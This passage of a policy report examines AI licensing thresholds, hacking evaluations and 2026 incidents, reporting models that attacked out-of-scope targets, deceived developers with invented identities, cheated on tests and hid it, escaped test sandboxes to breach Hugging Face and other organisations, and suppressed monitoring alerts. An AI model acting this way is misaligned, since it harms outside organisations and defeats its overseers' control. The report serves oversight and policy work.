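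Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the industry and covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the workload manageable, but the threshold would move away from the compute needed for a given dangerous capability. Suppose the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch gives for the most compute-intensive models, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls 3-fold. If a model with that capability sits exactly on the threshold this year, an equally dangerous model could be trained next year with one-fifteenth of the compute that would then trigger the rules. Heim and Koessler recognised that greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of harmless models above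 it is a reason to raise it.

### How far open-weight models trail

A trigger based on revenue rests on the assumption that rich companies build the dangerous models. Measuring how soon open-weight models catch up with the leading models is a good test of this, because several of the best open-weight models come from younger companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The test is imperfect because rich companies, including Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, also publish open weights.

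Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones, and because companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

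In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported results on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

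AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months before it. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. The results also provide no evidence about biological weapons.

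American and later results point the same way. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reached a similar verdict on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* adds that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2. By mid-October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

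A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. But a model can be dangerous without matching the leaders. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

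### Three triggers applied to ten models

The table applies each trigger separately to ten models from 2026 with published hacking results. Entries marked "probably" or "probably not" are inferred from older models by the same companies.

| Model and developer | Published result on hacking | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Over 10^26 FLOP? | Developer's revenue over $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Among the largest jumps AISI has seen | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
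| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Among the largest jumps AISI has seen | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Better than GLM-5.2, per CAISI | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Half of tasks that take experts about 3 hours | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Half of tasks that take experts about 3 hours | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
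| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the newest American models | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Level with Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks | Just under (estimate: 9.7 × 10^24) | No (estimate) | Unknown |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 5.7 months behind the closed frontier | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |

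The closed models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, since Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (2023) and 3.3 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The last estimates for Z.ai and Moonshot are 4.4 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24. Either company would have needed to increase its compute more than 17-fold in less than a year to pass 10^26, but only about twofold to pass 10^25.

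The European threshold therefore probably covers five of the ten, and the status of four others is unknown. DeepSeek V4-Pro is so close to the threshold that its coverage could depend on how compute is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, but they note that the EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If Epoch's estimate leaves out post-training, an extra 3.1% would put the model over the threshold. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10 to 20% of total compute for recent models.

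A threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably misses all five open-weight models, and how many of the other five it covers is unknown. The revenue trigger covers the Anthropic and OpenAI models and could cover five to ten models in all, depending on the revenue of three Chinese companies. That uncertainty probably makes no difference under the state laws, which exempt any developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of revenue.

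Whether these omissions matter depends on how dangerous a model has to be before a government would want to stop it. If the standard is Mythos Preview's ability in April, the revenue trigger covered both models that AISI singled out that month. If the standard is Opus 4.6's lower ability, the trigger may have missed the developer of an open-weight model that had reached that level on AISI's short tasks by June.

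### What the two criteria can select

Revenue and compute help identify the companies likely to reach a new level of capability first. In hacking, these companies have recently been about four to seven months ahead. A regulator that tests their models can use that time to warn software makers and hospitals, but it may miss the open-weight models that arrive later, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The rules could apply when either a developer has more than $500 million in revenue or a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This would cover models from Z.ai or Moonshot if they have passed the compute threshold, but it might still not cover DeepSeek V4-Pro.

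Lowering the compute threshold to 4 × 10^24 would cover V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. It would also cover much less capable models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24, and the number of these would grow every year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends thresholds as an easy though imperfect way to find models that might need attention.

Neither a company's revenue nor a model's training compute can serve as a pass criterion. Revenue can't distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4 Nano, a much weaker model from the same company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder, and better ones would barely change its training compute and would not change Moonshot's revenue. A regulator has to test a model to find out whether its safeguards work, or whether it can break into a network despite falling just under the threshold.

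## What experiments show about performance tests

A test is useful to a licensing authority only if dangerous models and safe ones get different results. The most informative experiments of 2026 gave several models the same task under the same conditions. Testers can now rank models by hacking ability quite well, but they are much less sure where on that ranking a model becomes too dangerous to release. Some results also change a great deal with the tester's methods.

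### Tests of hacking ability

AISI tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. No model had completed its 32-step range, The Last Ones, until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished the range.

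Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and finished three of their 20 runs between them, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by luck. The difference in average steps makes luck a less likely explanation. Small samples are a bigger problem when a model fails. If a regulator licensed any model that failed all ten attempts at the range, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would get a licence in about 35% of cases, even though an attacker could keep trying after ten failures.

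AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, which the April version had failed to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do. If a licence covered everything sold under one name, a developer could replace the version officials had tested with one that succeeded twice as often.

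| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
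| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and its builders planted a way in. AISI later built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a fictional company does sensitive research on a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. It has to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section without being told how.

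In December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. A test can hardly separate models more sharply. Mathur gives the numbers of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and notes that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

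Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into other machines. These conditions weaken the evidence about how the models would perform on real networks, but they matter less for the ranking, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages.

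Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that nobody should take the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A regulator might refuse a licence because of that risk, but somebody would first have to decide what share of vulnerable networks would justify a refusal.

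A second tester, Irregular, got the same ranking with different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, whose challenges can require a model to find new flaws in real software. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels. It also found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that Sol missed. Yet most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. A regulator who saw only these results might think Astra much less dangerous than would a regulator who saw only AISI's perfect score.

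OpenAI had already put Astra at the Critical level of its own safety framework. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting zero-days across hardened systems by itself, among other ways. OpenAI based its verdict partly on demonstrations, including one in which Astra took control of a computer by having the computer's browser open a single file. The verdict is compatible with Irregular's low scores because a model can meet this kind of threshold while failing most of a tester's challenges. A licensing law would have to specify whether a few successes are enough or the model must succeed reliably.

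Good tests also become less informative as models improve. Among the short tasks that AISI uses to follow progress, only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI can no longer determine the longest task either model could complete. Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models by success rate either, though GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. A licensing authority may not need a ranking. If its standard is whether a model can take over a hardened network without help, Zero Energy can still identify models that meet it, at least until developers start training models on similar networks.

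### A test of behaviour

A model that can break into a network may never do so without being told to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test, run before Astra's public release, of whether the model would keep to its task. AISI gave Astra what looked like an ordinary cybersecurity evaluation. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so when Astra attacked a website, it received an invented reply and nothing reached a real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such activity, to see what Astra would attempt without them.

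OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

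The ranking is harder to interpret because Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra might have stopped if a person had read the request and refused. The test is therefore better evidence about unattended agents than about agents with an attentive supervisor.

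Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI considered the main limitation of its results. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because AI agents had already attacked real targets during evaluations, including one run by AISI.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI reported that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. In the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI also wrote that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based part of its evidence on a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding product. Socket complained that the launch announcement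 had left out the independent findings about supply-chain attacks, although the system card described them.

Both sets of results may be right because the settings differ. A new model can be more careful than its predecessor with a customer's files but more reckless in a hacking exercise. Even a very large sample of ordinary work may contain few situations in which attacking someone else's software would help with the task. If a licensing law required each new model to take fewer unauthorised actions than the last, Astra would pass on OpenAI's evidence and fail on AISI's, so the law would have to name the settings that count. Averaging the results would also be unwise, because good conduct in thousands of office tasks would hide bad conduct in the setting where it could do the most damage.

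GPT-5.6 Sol shows why one test is not enough. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a regulator who tested only for that level of hacking ability would have approved it, but in the simulation it attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The clean result for GPT-5.5 is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of runs, because such failures are rare.

### Tests of safeguards

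AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards in the Zero Energy test too. The results therefore describe what someone might do after stealing a model's weights or defeating its safeguards, and what the developer's own agents might do if nothing blocked them. A regulator deciding on release would need to test the safeguards separately, because these results don't cover what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

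Attackers' methods improve, so a pass in a safeguard test can quickly go out of date. In February 2026 AISI published a technique called boundary point jailbreaking, which automatically produces universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many forbidden requests) against the best-defended systems. The same model could resist every attack known in January and fail in March. OpenAI re-tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which can show that old repairs still hold. It also runs new automated attacks, which are needed to find new weaknesses.

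Open-weight models need a different test, in which officials fine-tune the model themselves with roughly the money and skill they expect an attacker to have. In October AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not last after fine-tuning. If officials tested only the published weights, they could license a model that an expert might make dangerous with further training.

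### How the tester's choices change the result

A tester has to decide how many tokens a model may use before a run ends. AISI's short tasks stop after 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what models can do. Its range tests have allowed up to 100 million. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The lower limit would have ended that run about 3% of the way through, at a cost of less than $6. A regulator could have recorded a failure for a model that succeeds every time with a higher limit.

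Testers also need enough time. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Testers with two days' access could barely finish one run, although they could do several at once if the developer supplied enough computing power. A law that guarantees access but not enough time and computing power could produce many false negatives.

Models also cheat, which AISI defines as pursuing a task's goal by doing something that is forbidden or outside the task's scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried this at least occasionally in its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards, so a tester who wants to count cheating has to read the record of each run.

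A model's test result can depend more on how the tester scores cheating than on how well the model works. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, using different ways of scoring cheating: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. The estimate is shorter when runs in which the model cheated count as failures than when they count as successes. A rule that required stronger safeguards at 40 hours would apply to the model under two of METR's scoring methods but not under the third.

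METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so only the lowest figure was within the reliable range. The right way to score cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. A buyer who wants software work done honestly should count cheating as a failure. In a test of hacking ability, though, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown one of the skills officials worry about.

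Another choice is the harness, the software that passes a task to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the foundation gave Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

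The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize uses it for that purpose. But a licensing authority that wants to know what an attacker could do with a model should use the best harness available, because the attacker will. The puzzles are harmless, so neither score is evidence of danger. Scores on a cyberattack test could depend just as heavily on the harness, and AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results in its own tests.

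The test itself may also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI helped to screen in 2024 and that developers then widely used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems correctly could therefore have been marked wrong on about 16% of them. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would have raised their scores.

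In a test of dangerous capability, faulty checks make a model look weaker than it is and may let an unsafe one through. A harmless model can also look dangerous if it has already seen the questions. Many people outside OpenAI could examine SWE-bench Verified, yet its faults remained through about 18 months of heavy use. Similar faults would be harder to find in a classified benchmark, such as the one under Executive Order 14409, because fewer people can notice errors in the answer key.

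### Ability in a test and help in the real world

An AI model that can give detailed information about viruses may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

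Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 9-point reduction in the completion rate to a 6-point increase, which would almost double the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed roughly 640 people, about four times as many as took part.

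The trial is still the best available evidence that a model with a high score on a biology test may help a novice less than the score suggests. A regulator that refused every high-scoring model might therefore block some that add little danger. But the trial does not show how much the models would help a trained biologist. It also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested newer ones, which may give better practical advice.

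Trials like this are too slow to run before every release, but they could help regulators interpret faster tests. If the models in a trial also took a two-day laboratory knowledge test, researchers could begin to see which scores correspond to success in actual laboratory work. They would need to repeat the trial with newer models, because one trial gives only one data point on how scores relate to success.

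Hacking tests are closer to real-world conditions because a model doesn't need steady hands or a laboratory to attack a computer. In Zero Energy, the Astra models completed the whole task without human help. But AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal with stolen passwords who used a model for its speed might achieve more than the criminal or the model could alone.

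### Whether test results predict harm

No published study appears to have compared models' safety results before release with the harm they caused afterwards, and no one has published false negative and false positive rates for a safety test. Regulators can measure how consistently a model behaves in a test, but they have to guess how well its test behavior predicts what will happen after release.

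The closest thing to a natural experiment came in spring 2026. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But the two models also differed in who could use them, which safeguards they had and how much warning defenders received, so a difference in later harm would be weak evidence about whether test scores predict harm.

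A study of whether test results predict harm would have to record each model's results before release and define in advance what counts as harm, such as a confirmed attack within 12 months. It would also have to track how many people used each model and with what safeguards, because a model with ten million users may be involved in more attacks than a more dangerous one with a thousand.

The hardest part of evaluating a performance test is finding out whether the models that failed would have caused harm. If a regulator keeps them off the market, nobody can count the false positives, meaning the harmless models that failed. A regulator could let a small, closely monitored group use models that narrowly fail, but that would be reckless when the feared harm is a pandemic.

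Small samples also make a test's catch rate hard to measure. If a test caught 7 of 10 unsafe models, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. To estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 80 unsafe models. If they found five a year, collecting 80 would take 16 years, and the test would be long out of date by then.

Researchers can get error rates sooner by creating the unsafe models themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains some models to have a hidden fault and another team tries to identify them. Because the first team knows which models are faulty, it can count the second team's mistakes. AISI used such a game in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. These error rates apply to planted faults, and faults that develop by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

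Developers already record minor misbehaviour, which could provide many more cases than serious harm for checking whether simulations predict real conduct. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the simulation predicts real conduct, Astra should also overstep its instructions more often in records of similar security work, once researchers have adjusted for differences in tasks and safeguards. OpenAI could check this in its own logs, and a licensing authority could require every developer to do the same a few months after release.

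## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

Nobody has published error rates for safety tests, so much of the evidence on how dangerous systems are detected comes from accidents. In 2026 AI agents (models connected to tools so that they can act on a computer by themselves) got into the systems of several real organisations, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Four questions about each case matter for licensing: whether the developer was large enough for a law like California's to cover it; whether the model was on sale, in training or under test; who noticed and how long it took; and whether a check before release would have come in time.

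### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment it believed it had sealed off from the internet. It had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. Agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype that only a few employees used and that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged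 messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's own dates show how many chances it had to step in:

- On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet, because its task needed a file it couldn't open. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
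- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, and on 20 July it connected its own agents with the breach.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, largely by using its own AI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own system nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the unauthorised internet access of 26 May.

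Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had built a message board or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it. The monitoring worked at least in part, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

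### Breaches found by looking back

OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

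Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, ran the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had internet access, although the models had been told they did not. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise and gained access to their systems with basic methods. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data.

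The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. Software it published on a public registry ran on 15 outside systems before the registry's own security systems removed it. An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases are not enough to conclude that newer models behave better.

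Meta and Google also had cases in tests that Irregular ran. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Who first noticed these cases, and how soon, is unclear. The cases may not be independent, because a fault in a shared testing contractor's set-up can affect several developers at once.

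An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote other files to an internal server, and that the government had started a forensic investigation. YAC News is a minor outlet, but California's later lawsuit against OpenAI also cites incidents involving Australian government websites.

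Unsanctioned actions also occurred in government tests, where AISI recorded 19 in 122 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports 10 runs with unauthorised action on the live internet. The agents ran on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

### Incidents since September

By September OpenAI had tightened its security, but on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until staff intervened, because nothing stopped it automatically. In the July breach, agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a first foothold to administrator-level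 control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters, so two hours is a long time to leave an escaped agent running.

In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that relies on such alerts may not know what it has missed.

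On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, looking for administrators' login details and records of models' results on its mathematics benchmark. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was running the agents to see how they behave when their task is impossible, and had told them never to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report, adds that some agents found their way back to the real website after Trajectory Labs had moved the experiment to a copy. Epoch AI itself noticed the activity. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

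In another October case, the AI company Cohere said that a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions this in passing.

### When testing held a model back

Internal tests have also kept at least one model off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it in September. Reuters reported that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

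OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra that month, with limits. It had placed the model at the Critical level for cyber capability, so it gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Such limits also hinder defenders, who use the same skills. OpenAI later gave selected customers access to another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

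In both cases OpenAI tested a model before release and acted on the result, much as a licensing authority would want. But OpenAI also set the standard, and outsiders can't tell how consistently the company applied it. AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task in a simulation, and OpenAI released that model but shelved its successor for a similar fault. The successor may have been worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter. With a published pass mark, outsiders could tell which.

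Nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model, and the Hugging Face prototype caused its damage through employee use.

### The cases side by side

All the developers in the table have annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the state laws.

| Case | Developer | Model's status | Who noticed, and when | Would a check before release have come in time? |
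|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Mainly an internal prototype under test | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | No |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Three models under test | Anthropic, up to about three months later | Not for the internal research model; unclear for the others |
| Meta's case at Irregular | Meta | Under test | Unknown | Unknown |
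| Google's case at Irregular | Google | Under test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | Experimental agents under test | Unknown | Probably not |
| AISI's 122 runs | Anthropic and OpenAI | Under outside test | AISI; delay unknown | Yes, if AISI had run this test before release |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI | In training | OpenAI, within minutes | No |
| Epoch AI's website, October | Google, according to Trajectory Labs | In use by a research company | Epoch AI, while it was happening | Possibly, if the check had included impossible tasks |
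| Qwen3.8, October | Alibaba | Under outside test | Cohere, during the test | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Awaiting release | OpenAI, before release | Yes; OpenAI shelved it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Awaiting release | OpenAI, before release | Yes; OpenAI restricted it |

### Why a release licence would often have come too late

If licences were required only for release, the Hugging Face prototype would never have needed one. Neither would the model that escaped during training on 20 September, unless OpenAI had later decided to sell it. Both cases support the concern about internal deployment that Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023.

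The case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a different limit of release checks. The administration had approved its broad release only days before agents using it took part in the breach. Those agents ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how readily models attacked systems outside their task, and found that the software and instructions ChatGPT uses could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI has an interest in that result. But if the figure is roughly right, an authority that tested GPT-5.6 as customers receive it could have approved it with good reason, and the approval would not have affected how OpenAI used the same model in its own laboratory.

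A licence for training or internal testing would have applied early enough, but an authority would have had little to test before the prototype existed. It could have inspected the test environment instead. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal its mistake, and an inspector could have done this without knowing anything about the model. An inspection might have failed at OpenAI, where agents used a flaw that nobody knew about, so OpenAI also needed a rule for what to do once agents had got out.

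If the law had required OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June, officials would have heard by 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline, 11 days before the break-in began. Under California's 15-day deadline, they might not have heard until 12 July, when agents were already inside. OpenAI's own staff looked at the alert and let the tests continue, so officials would still have needed enough expertise to see why the tests should be halted, as well as the power to halt them.

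Most of these accidents happened during tests. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off will therefore create more chances for accidents, unless it also sets security standards for the testers. AISI's experience suggests that those standards should apply to government testers too.

### What company size and compute would have identified

A revenue threshold would have covered every developer in the table, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The experiments OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. Covering OpenAI does not help a regulator decide which of those models to worry about. OpenAI was also already subject to California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months.

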